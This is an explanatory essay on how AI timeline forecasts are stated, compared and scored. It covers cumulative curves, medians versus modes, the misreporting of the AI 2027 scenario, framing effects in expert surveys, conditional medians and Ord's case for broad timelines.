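# Stating and scoring AI timeline forecasts: single numbers, ranges and comparisons

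## What a timeline forecast asserts

An AI timeline forecast is a claim about when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. Researchers, heads of AI companies, professional forecasters and bloggers publish these forecasts in very different forms. Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that can do whatever a human mind can) within two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). The blogger Scott Alexander gives three probabilities in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*: 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Others say only that AGI is unlikely any time soon.

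Some of these forecasters surely disagree, but establishing that takes work. They make different kinds of claims, such as a range of years, a set of probabilities or just the word "unlikely", and they may not have the same event in mind.

### Two forecasters and one milestone

Suppose Ana and Ben are both forecasting the year in which AI systems become able to do 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely in 2023. *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written dialogue between Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, contains forecasts of nearly the same event, which is about as precisely defined as such events get in this field. In this report, a milestone is a stated level of AI capability whose arrival date someone is forecasting. Ana and Ben have agreed on a panel that will rule on whether the milestone has arrived, and when. Forecasters call that ruling the resolution of the question.

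Here is how likely each of them thinks it is that the milestone will have arrived by the end of the given year.

| By the end of | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 93% |
| Ben | 4% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Each entry is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability. Ana and Ben give exact numbers, so these are point credences. Joining the entries in one row gives that forecaster's cumulative curve. If T is the date on which the milestone arrives, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t), the probability that it arrives on or before date t. The curve never falls, because a milestone that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2032. It need not reach 100%. Ana leaves 7% for arrival after 2060 or never, and Ben leaves 10%.

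The probability that a milestone arrives within a span of years is the probability that it arrives by the end of the span minus the probability that it arrives before the span begins. Ana's credence is 30% for arrival by the end of 2030 and 50% by the end of 2032, so her credence that the milestone arrives in 2031 or 2032 is 50% − 30% = 20%.

You can also read the curve from a probability to a date. The date at which the curve reaches a given probability is a quantile. Ana's 10% quantile is the end of 2028, and Ben's is the end of 2030. The 50% quantile, or median, is 2032 for Ana and 2040 for Ben. Ana's median means she thinks the milestone is as likely to come by the end of 2032 as to come later or not at all. It doesn't commit her to expecting the milestone in 2032 itself.

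The 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, which leaves a tenth of the probability on each side. Ana's is 2028–2050 and Ben's is 2030–2060. Both intervals are wide, yet each forecaster still gives a 20% chance that the true date falls outside theirs.

The mode is the single most likely year. The table is too coarse to show it exactly, but Ben's curve climbs by 3 points a year in 2029 and 2030, by 5 points a year in 2031 and 2032, by just under 4 a year from then until 2040, and more slowly after that. If the curve is reasonably smooth, his mode is 2031 or 2032, eight or nine years before his median. The median is later because Ben's forecast includes a great many late years, which together hold a lot of probability even though none of them is very likely.

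Confusing modes with medians has already led to misreporting. In April 2025 a group of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes people. Kokotajlo's median had by then moved later, to 2028. The group kept 2027 because it was still his mode and because changing it would have been a nuisance, as Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Several newspapers later compared that mode with newer figures based on medians and reported a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected those reports in January 2026. Kokotajlo's views had moved, but the like-for-like change in his AGI median was from 2028 to December 2030.

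Even a single year is ambiguous, because it could refer to the start, middle or end of that year. When the group charted its members' old medians, it had to interpret answers such as "2030", and it chose the middle of the year. Ana's and Ben's dates all refer to the end of a year.

### Four statements that sound alike

Consider four things that a person might assert about the milestone:

- There is a 30% chance that it arrives by the end of 2030.
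- There is an 80% chance that it arrives between the end of 2028 and the end of 2050.
- The chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 is somewhere from 10% to 30%.
- It is likelier to arrive by the end of 2040 than to arrive later or never.

Ana's 30% is her probability for a single date, 2030. It fixes only one point on her probability curve, so someone else could also give 30% for 2030 and have a median of 2070.

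The claim about 2028 to 2050 gives a range of years at a stated probability. People often leave out the probability, which is half of the claim. Hassabis's two to three years, counted from October 2026, point to roughly 2028 or 2029, but the phrase doesn't indicate how likely he thinks arrival in that window is. A 50% chance would be a very different forecast from a 95% chance.

"From 10% to 30%" is a range of probabilities for a single date, which philosophers also call an imprecise credence. Ana and Ben each give an exact number for 2030, but a reader who cannot choose between their forecasts might give a range like this. On a graph with years along the bottom and probabilities up the side, Ana's 80% interval is a horizontal stretch and the undecided reader's range is a vertical one. Ana is unsure about the date but sure of her probabilities, while the undecided reader is unsure which probability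 to adopt. A later section discusses whether that is reasonable. Some ranges of this kind have only one stated end. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under.

The undecided reader could equally say that the median lies somewhere between 2032 and 2040. It is easy to misread this as "the milestone will probably come between 2032 and 2040", which nobody in the story believes. Ana gives only a 30% chance to arrival between the end of 2032 and the end of 2040 (80 − 50), and so does Ben (50 − 20).

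Finally, "likelier by the end of 2040 than later or never" is a comparative judgement, which ranks two possibilities without giving either a number. Ana accepts it because she gives the first possibility 80% and the second 20%. Ben does not, because he gives each exactly 50%. Comparisons can also rank one event against another, or put events in order of arrival without dating them.

In November 2025 a writer on an online forum expressed a forecast in nearly all of these ways in one thread. The writer thought AGI in the near future was extremely improbable, and less likely than a third-party candidate winning a US presidential election. To get a firmer figure, the writer looked up the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, which had given one independent candidate about 1 chance in 5,000 in 2016. The writer then put the probability of AGI by the end of 2034 at "0.00% to 0.02%", with a confidence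 interval of over 95%. When asked what the 95% meant, the writer replied that more than 95 of 100 such predictions would contain the correct probability, "whatever that ends up meaning".

A range of probabilities that AGI will arrive by the end of 2034 is hard to interpret. By then we will know whether AGI has arrived, but not what the correct probability was, so we can't check whether it fell inside the range. A forecast range of years can be checked if AGI arrives, because the arrival date will fall inside or outside it.

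A reply in the thread suggested a similar claim that makes sense. The writer might be 95% sure that ten times as much study would end in a probability between 0.00% and 0.02%. That is a forecast of the writer's own future opinion, and it doesn't specify what the writer would conclude in the other 5% of cases. If further study would lead the writer to 1% in those cases and to 0.01% in the rest, the writer's credence today should be 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 0.06%, which is three times the top of the stated range. The writer eventually settled for "less than 0.02%" and dropped the 95%.

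### One word, many events

Unlike Ana and Ben, public forecasters mostly don't forecast the same milestone, and this can cause more confusion than the form of a statement does.

"AGI" is the term that most often makes a forecast ambiguous. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an organisation that tests AI systems, lists some of the competing definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels of AGI, and ChatGPT already qualified for the lowest, "Emerging AGI". Other definitions use economic thresholds, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world GDP. A person could consistently hold that AGI arrived years ago under one of these definitions and is still decades away under another.

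People do differ in this way. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man specified a definition or a test. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed a Google vice president who dates AGI to the first large language models, as well as researchers who think today's systems still don't qualify. Ethan Mollick takes AGI to be AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* he judges a new model to be "almost" there. Hassabis proposes a much harder test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive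 general relativity.

*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on whether anyone will be able to score AGI forecasts, compares two of them. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, has a median of 2050 for AI that beats professionals in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost. That median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Without a definition for the 2027 forecast, nobody can tell how much of the 23-year gap is real disagreement.

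The original definition of "transformative AI", quoted in *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is based on effects on the world, whereas most definitions of AGI are based on what a system can do. The gap between AGI and transformative AI depends on how fast firms adopt the technology and what governments permit, so a person with a firm date for AGI would need a second forecast to get a date for transformative AI. This term is used loosely too, and CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* found definitions ranging from effects AI is already having to the full industrial-revolution standard.

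The remote-jobs milestone is more precise, but it is about whether AI *could* do the jobs, and employers might keep paying people for years after it could. In the comments on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo separated four events that readers had been conflating and gave his best guess at their order: AI becomes able to do 99% of remote work, then able to overpower humanity, then able to do 99% of all work, including physical work, and finally has actually taken over that work. He expected the first three within a single year and the last some time later.

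A shared definition lets readers see where forecasters disagree. In 2023 the three forecasters in that dialogue gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for the same question about remote jobs, so the differences didn't come from the wording. One person's dates will also differ from milestone to milestone. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the "Automated Coder" milestone as the point at which an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, and a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" as one that matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's medians for the two were about a year apart, late 2029 and December 2030. Lifland's were about three years apart, early 2032 and January 2035. Comparing Kokotajlo's date for the expert with Lifland's date for the coder would suggest that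 they disagreed by little more than a year, but they differed by at least two years on each milestone.

Commenters on *The case for AGI by 2030* discussed a survey in which AI researchers gave a 25% chance that AI could do all tasks better than a human by 2032, and a 50% chance that all jobs would be automated by 2116. Part of the gap between those dates comes from comparing a 25% forecast with a 50% one, but the respondents still put the automation of jobs much later. One commenter suspected that they had not thought about it very carefully. That may be right, but they may also have taken "can do" and "automate" to mean different things, as Kokotajlo does.

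### Why the form matters

The form of a forecast limits how people can use it later, including how they can score it. Once 2030 is over, they can score Ana's 30% and Ben's 10% for accuracy. A forecast of two to three years with no probability can at most be judged right or wrong, and only if people agree on what event it predicted.

Combining forecasts also requires numbers of the same kind for the same event. A reader who trusts Ana and Ben equally can average their credences for 2030 to get 20%, but can't average "more likely than not" with "unlikely" in a comparable way.

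Medians alone can also mislead someone making plans. Suppose a researcher is considering a project that will run until the end of 2030 and will be worthless if the milestone arrives first. She needs to know the chance of arrival by that date, which is 30% if Ana is right and 10% if Ben is. If she hears only their medians, 2032 and 2040, the project will look safe on both views, even though on Ana's it has a 30% chance of being worthless.

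## Single probabilities and single years

The quickest way to get a timeline forecast from someone is to ask for one point on their cumulative curve. You can either name a year and ask how likely the milestone is to have arrived by then (a fixed-year question), or name a probability and ask by what year the milestone is that likely to have arrived (a fixed-probability question).

Ana answers 50% when asked how likely the milestone is by the end of 2032, and 2032 when asked for the year by which it is 50% likely. Both answers give the same point on the same curve, so it shouldn't matter which question she gets.

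### The same curve, asked about in two ways

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 responded. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

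The team asked half of the respondents fixed-probability questions, about how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. The other half got fixed-year questions, which according to the paper covered 10, 25 and 50 years ahead. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the results from the group that ran the survey, lists 10, 20 and 50 years, except that a typo changed 50 to 40 in the HLMI question.

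The typo happens to allow a direct comparison of the two halves at 40 years. The median respondent in the first half thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, compared with 30% in the second half.

The table below makes the same comparison for several occupations. Each row uses a number of years covered by both halves' answers. The third column comes from people asked for a year, and the fourth from people asked for a probability.

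| What AI becomes able to do | Years ahead | Chance, from people asked for a year | Chance, from people asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver's job | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson's job | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon's job | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher's job | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Every job | 50 | 10% | 3% |
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 | 50% | 30% |

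In every row but the first, the people who supplied a probability were more sceptical than those who supplied a year. For the AI researcher's job they were five times as sceptical, a large difference given that the two questions mean the same thing.

Grace and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for gender, citations, seniority and region. In it, respondents given fixed-probability questions put HLMI about 29% fewer years away than respondents given fixed-year questions. A 95% interval calculated from the same figures runs from 1% to 49%, so the estimate is imprecise and would be weak evidence on its own. But the team saw a framing effect in all its prediction questions and in its pilot studies, so chance is a poor explanation.

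Psychologists had documented the effect before, but the team found no clear guidance on which kind of question produces more accurate forecasts, so it combined the answers to both. It fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and took the mean of all the curves. The result was a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45.

That is a fair compromise when nobody knows which half is nearer the truth, but it makes the headline figure of 45 years depend partly on how many people got each kind of question. Earlier surveys had asked only for years. When AI Impacts compared its results with theirs, it rightly used only the respondents who were also asked for years. Otherwise a change in the questions could be mistaken for a change in expert opinion.

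You can run the same check on yourself by writing down the year by which you think the milestone is 50% likely and, a day later, writing down how likely you think it is by that year. If the second answer is 30%, you don't yet have a settled curve, and neither number deserves much weight.

The description of the event had an even larger effect than the form of the question. Some respondents were asked about particular occupations and then about all occupations. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance that AI could do every job within 20 years was 0.01%, compared with 10% for HLMI among people asked about HLMI directly. The chance for every job should be at least as high as the chance for HLMI, because jobs consist of tasks and AI that can do every task can do every job.

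### The surveys since 2016

The team has repeated the survey several times. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 37 years, by around 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which estimated a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 estimate.

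AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly all the same questions as the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so new wording can't explain much of the 13-year shift. The change between surveys is therefore easier to trust than the date from any one survey, which still depends on the decision to average the answers of two groups who disagree.

Researchers answered the next round in December 2024. In July 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, told AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the results were still to come. They came out in September 2026. A forecast of "in ten years" counts from the day the respondent wrote it, so a reader who counts from the day of publication will add 21 months to it.

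### The likeliest year and the median year

A forecaster who has a probability distribution over years must choose which single year to report, and the choice can move the date by most of a decade. For example, Ben's distribution has a mode of 2031 or 2032 and a median of 2040.

The median year and the peak year differ because a milestone that hasn't arrived can't arrive before today, but it could arrive 50 years late. Probability is concentrated in the near years and thins out into a long tail of distant ones, a shape statisticians call right-skewed. When a forecaster moves a little probability from the early years to the far end of the tail, the median gets later, but the peak can stay where it was.

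A standard right-skewed curve, the lognormal distribution, shows how big the gap can be. Let m be the median waiting time and let σ measure the spread (it is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time). Then

mode = m × e^(−σ²).

A lognormal forecast with a median of 10 years and a σ of 0.8 has an 80% interval from 3.6 to 28 years. Its mode, the point where the probability density is highest, is 10 × e^(−0.64), or about 5.3 years. The twelve months around the mode hold only about 7% of the probability, and the milestone has about a 21% chance of arriving by the mode.

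So a forecaster's "most likely year" can be a year by which they think the milestone probably won't have arrived. Ben's most likely year is 2032, but he gives only a 20% chance of arrival by the end of it. If one newspaper reports Ana's median and another reports Ben's mode, both will print "2032". Anyone who reads both will conclude that Ana and Ben agree, although Ana thinks arrival by then is two and a half times as likely as Ben does.

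### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

Many readers of Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario *AI 2027* took the year in its title to be the authors' forecast.

The two authors' medians for AGI, as AI Futures Project later collected them, were these:

| When they held it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as work on the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
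| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When the writing of *AI 2027* began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. It was never Lifland's median, which was 2038 at the time. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained the date by saying that the team had started from Kokotajlo's median and that 2027 was still close to the team's modal year at publication.

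*AI 2027* could have been clearer about what the year in its title represented. The introduction describes the story as one of many possible futures, and a footnote explained that 2027 was a mode. But further down, beside a passage where AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything within a year, the authors wrote that this was "roughly our median guess". They seem to have meant the speed of the change, since they added that it could go five times slower or faster, but a hurried reader could easily think they meant the date. In November 2025 they added a plain statement to the introduction that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

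When the scenario came out, Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly that there was a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast. This is compatible with 2027 being the mode. In the lognormal example above, the forecaster also gave about a one-in-five chance of arrival earlier than the most likely year.

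The press reports of a delay appeared in January 2026. A Guardian article, which the Irish Examiner carried as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, began with the news that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a leading doomsayer who was rethinking the date of humanity's end. Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) went furthest, opening by claiming that he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034.

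The first half of that is wrong even as a summary of the story. In the scenario, the world does not end in April 2027, since that October congressional committees are sending out subpoenas and the White House is setting up an oversight committee. The second half implies that his forecast slipped by seven years, but his median for AGI, a different milestone from superintelligence, had moved by about two and a half.

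AI Futures Project identified several kinds of mistake in the coverage. Some articles confused the mode with the median, and some implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several took their newer figure from a forecasting model that the group released in December 2025. That model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor did, according to the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Reporters attributed the figure on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but it came from Lifland's settings.

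The website figure was the date the model produces when every setting is at its median value, so it wasn't strictly a median either. That date can be far from the median of the model's results. Suppose a model has two stages, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years. The median for each stage is 2 years, so the model gives a total of 4 years with median settings. But the nine equally likely combinations have totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, and the median of those is 10.

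The authors accepted some of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They also wrote to each publication. According to a comment under the post by AI Futures Project, only one replied, and it denied that anything in its article was wrong.

One critic on an online forum found it slightly disingenuous to build the scenario around the mode, given medians of 2028 and 2031, and worried that once 2027 had passed the public would dismiss its authors as people who are always wrong. One author replied that using the mode is fine if it lies between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. Another participant compared the scenario to a project plan. Someone who expects a job to take six months may still write a step-by-step plan that adds up to four, because the other two months are for delays that nobody can specify in advance.

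The project comparison explains well why a detailed story tends to come out early. The writer has to describe what happens next, and an unforeseen one-year delay is hard to write as a chapter. For the same reason, a story's date is a bad substitute for a forecast. There were good reasons to set the story in 2027, but the critic correctly predicted what would happen to a year in a title with no probability beside it.

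### Reading the revisions

A single probability can be just as hard to turn into a year. To chart Kokotajlo's views back to 2018, Lifland had to work from Kokotajlo's forecast of 30% by 2040 on the forecasting site Metaculus. Lifland guessed that this meant a median of "something like 2070". By early 2020 Kokotajlo's figure for 2040 was 40%, which Lifland turned into a median of about 2050. The chart therefore shows a rise of ten percentage points as a 20-year drop in the median, and most of that drop depends on Lifland's guesses about the rest of Kokotajlo's probability distribution.

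The group's forecasts moved again in August 2026, when the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier dates, partly because the group judged that events were running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave probabilities for fixed dates: 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035 for an AI that could replace a company's human coders. His median must be earlier than January 2030, but those two numbers don't determine how much earlier.

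The same update made the forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, for example. The forecasters admitted that they hadn't been clear about this earlier, and that some of them had already been making this assumption while their published notes implied the opposite. Part of any difference between a January median and an August one may therefore come from the new assumption.

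*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites another update from the group, published in November 2026 and titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". This title also contains a year but no probability.

### If it arrives at all, when?

People who doubt that a milestone will ever arrive may have no answer to a fixed-probability question such as "By what year is AGI 90% likely?" One solution is to ask how likely the milestone is to arrive before some distant date and, if it does arrive by then, when they expect it.

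The Forecasting Research Institute put both questions to its LEAP panel in April and May 2026. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Supposing that it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, also give 80%, and their median year is 2047. (Strictly, panellists forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and a comment under *Introducing LEAP* describes how the institute restored similar wording to an earlier result after first reporting it as a plain probability.)

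The 2050 figure is a conditional median, because it takes for granted that AGI arrives before 2100. To get an ordinary, unconditional median you have to put the doubt back in. Imagine one forecaster who holds all of the experts' figures. If G(t) is her conditional curve, her unconditional curve for any date before 2100 is

F(t) = 0.8 × G(t).

So her probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. She thinks AGI probably won't arrive by 2050, but most people would take "median 2050" to mean the opposite.

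Her unconditional median is the date at which F reaches 50%, which happens when her conditional curve, G, reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between her 50% quantile, 2050, and her 75% quantile, 2065, so if the curve climbs steadily between them, the date is about 2057. The gap between Nathan Benaich's "AGI 2027" and the panel's figure then grows from 23 years to about 30.

The correction from a conditional to an unconditional median grows quickly as a forecaster becomes less sure of arrival before 2100. If she gives it a 95% probability, her unconditional median is the 53% quantile of her conditional distribution, which is barely later than her conditional median. At 60%, it is the 83% quantile. Below 50%, she has no unconditional median before 2100, however early her conditional median is.

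The cutoff date in a question also affects the answer. Ben's median is 2040, and he gives 90% to arrival by 2060. If you ask him when the milestone will arrive, assuming it comes by 2060, he gives the date at which his curve reaches half of 90%, which is in 2039. If you assume it comes by 2040, he gives the date at which the curve reaches half of 50%, which is in early 2034. The earlier cutoff makes his answer five years earlier, even though his forecast is the same.

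Other conditions are harder to remove. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 for HLMI assumes that science continues without disruption, and AI Futures Project now assumes the fastest feasible progress. To remove a condition like that, you need to know how likely it is to hold and what the forecaster expects if it fails. Suppose someone gives 50% to AGI by 2035 if nobody slows AI down and 20% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. Her unconditional chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%. The LEAP panel's two numbers are enough to calculate an unconditional chance because the second term is zero, since AGI can't arrive by 2050 if it doesn't arrive before 2100.

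### The median of a panel

They are enough for one forecaster who holds both, but perhaps no one on the panel does. The 80% and the 2050 are the middle answers to two different questions, and different people may have given them. Here is an invented panel of three.

| | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median year if it arrives by then | Unconditional median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panellist | 95% | 2050 | shortly after 2050 |
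| Second panellist | 80% | 2070 | later than 2070 |
| Third panellist | 45% | 2040 | none before 2100 |

This panel's medians are 80% and 2050, the same as the experts', though no panellist holds both views. Combining the two medians as above would put the unconditional median somewhat after 2050. But the middle of the three panellists' own unconditional medians is the second panellist's, which is later than 2070.

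Averaging whole curves, as Grace and colleagues did, at least produces a single consistent curve, but it may not resemble anyone's view either. Their overall curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 45 years, while the figure was 30 years for respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

With a two-step question, the remedy is to calculate each panellist's unconditional median from their own two answers, count anyone without one as later than 2100, and only then take the median across panellists.

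## Ranges of years and whole distributions

To show their uncertainty, forecasters usually give a range of years, most often an 80% interval. Ana's is 2028–2050, which leaves 10% of her probability on each side. Arrival in 2055 wouldn't refute her forecast, because one in five of her 80% intervals should miss. But if half of her 80% intervals on many different questions missed, she made them too narrow.

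### What the interval leaves out

Two forecasters can give the same 80% interval but distribute the probability inside it differently. Another forecaster could share Ana's interval of 2028–2050 but have a median of 2045. Ana gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2032, while this forecaster might give 15%, so they should make quite different plans for the next six years.

The interval also doesn't show how the probability beyond its ends is distributed. Ana splits her last 10% into 3% for the 2050s and 7% for later or never. Someone with the same interval might put the whole 10% on never. Someone who puts 15% on never has no 90% quantile, so their 80% interval has no upper end.

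When an interval has an upper end, small changes in the forecaster's probabilities move it much more than they move the lower end. Ana's curve rises by 10 percentage points a year just after 2028 but by only 3 points in the whole decade after 2050. If she took one point off every entry in her table, the lower end of her interval would move by about five weeks and the upper end by more than three years. A commenter on an online forum pointed out that Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence has run from 2027 to 2195. The upper end shows that he gives about a 10% chance to superintelligence arriving very late or never, but the specific year 2195 is not meaningful.

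Intervals with different probabilities, such as 50% and 80%, are hard to compare, because converting one into another requires guessing the shape of the forecaster's probability distribution. In 2026 a forum writer charted changes since 2023 in the AGI dates given by well-known forecasters. The forecasters had reported different kinds of interval, so the writer had to guess or extrapolate to convert them all to 80% intervals.

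Suppose Ana had published only her 50% interval, which runs from her 25% quantile to her 75% quantile. If we join the entries in her table with straight lines, that interval is mid-2030 to about August 2039. On a symmetrical bell curve, an 80% interval is 1.9 times as wide as a 50% interval. A chart-maker who assumed a bell curve would stretch Ana's range around its middle and get an 80% interval from May 2026 to late 2043. The early end of that interval has already passed, and the late end is seven years earlier than the late end of her actual 80% interval.

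### From three answers to a curve

Surveys face the same problem on a larger scale, because they usually collect only three points from each person and researchers have to supply the rest of the curve. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey completed by 164 attendees of three AI conferences held in the summer of 2018. For each of five milestones, respondents gave the number of years until it was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers by least squares, as Grace and colleagues had done.

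A gamma distribution is a right-skewed curve with two adjustable numbers, shape and scale. Least squares picks the pair that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the answers. With three answers and only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually can't pass through all three.

A gamma curve fits Ana's answers badly. Counting from the end of 2026, her three answers are 2, 6 and 24 years. A gamma curve that passes through the first two reaches 90% after 13 or 14 years, around 2040, a decade before her 90% date. A least-squares fit would spread the error over all three points and so misstate her early dates as well. Her tail is too long for this family of curves, and the same is probably true of many people who think AI will come either soon or after a long, unforeseen delay.

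A gamma curve also rises to 100% eventually, so it can't fit the view of someone who thinks the milestone may never arrive. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never". Fifteen respondents gave at least one such answer, and all 15 did so for the hardest milestone, AI that can do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do. The team understandably left these answers out of the numerical analysis, but the resulting curve describes only the people who expect the milestone to arrive. If the team had averaged everyone's curves and counted the 15 as flat lines at zero, the combined curve could never have risen above about 91%.

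The method of summarising the answers also affects the result. For a single system able to do 99% of paid tasks, the median answers for the three probabilities were 30, 50 and 100 years. The team's combined curve reached the same probabilities after 28, 56 and 99 years. The means of the raw answers were higher, at 58, 106 and 219 years, because a few very large answers raise a mean but barely affect a median.

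### Ord's case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in a 2026 essay that nearly everyone should have "broad timelines", meaning a distribution that gives serious probability both to arrival within a few years and to arrival decades from now. Most people instead discuss timelines as a contest between short and long.

Ord starts from the fact that well-informed people have kept disagreeing as the evidence came in. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. To hold a narrow range despite such disagreement, you must think it very unlikely that the people who disagree with you see the matter more clearly. Ord says that if they really are your peers, they see it more clearly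 about half the time. They also come from different fields and have evidence and rules of thumb that no one person is well placed to judge.

Ord's other premise is that many of these experts have wide distributions themselves, including the ones famous for short timelines. His main example is Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also points out that the three forecasters in the 2023 dialogue about remote jobs had similarly shaped curves, stretched by different amounts, and that these overlapped a good deal even though their medians were far apart.

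If individual experts are this unsure and also disagree with one another, someone who gives weight to several of them should be even less sure. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

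He thinks a single number leaves out most of this. On his reading of Kokotajlo's curve, the chance of arrival is 28% during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

This is a good argument against narrow ranges, but it doesn't settle how wide a range should be. Some of the disagreement comes from people forecasting different events, and Ord's milestone is vague enough that part of his 97-year interval may reflect uncertainty about what would count. When a commenter objected to the vagueness, Ord replied that he wants to know how long people have to prepare, and that a precise definition would only add a second forecast, of the time between the precisely defined event and the one that matters. That is a fair defence of using the milestone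 for planning, but the vagueness still makes the forecast hard to check.

Applying both premises can also count the same doubt twice. If Kokotajlo has already widened his curve because Erdil might be right, widening it again because Erdil disagrees is a mistake. But many public forecasts probably don't include that allowance. One commenter on the essay gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter said these numbers were close to a view formed without deferring to others, and were given that way to keep people from deferring to each other in a circle. After deference, the commenter's distribution was a bit wider and its median later. Ord's extra widening is appropriate for forecasts stated before deference.

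The Kokotajlo curve that Ord described was also soon out of date. In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported that its forecasters' medians for this milestone had become about a year and a half earlier over three months. If new evidence can shift a median that much that quickly, a range only two or three years wide is hard to defend.

### Acting on a wide curve

Some parts of a wide distribution can deserve more attention than others. Ord wants governments to hedge more against transformative AI arriving early, but he suspects that people already working on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more to pay off. For instance, it takes about five years to plan, write and publish a book and for it to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

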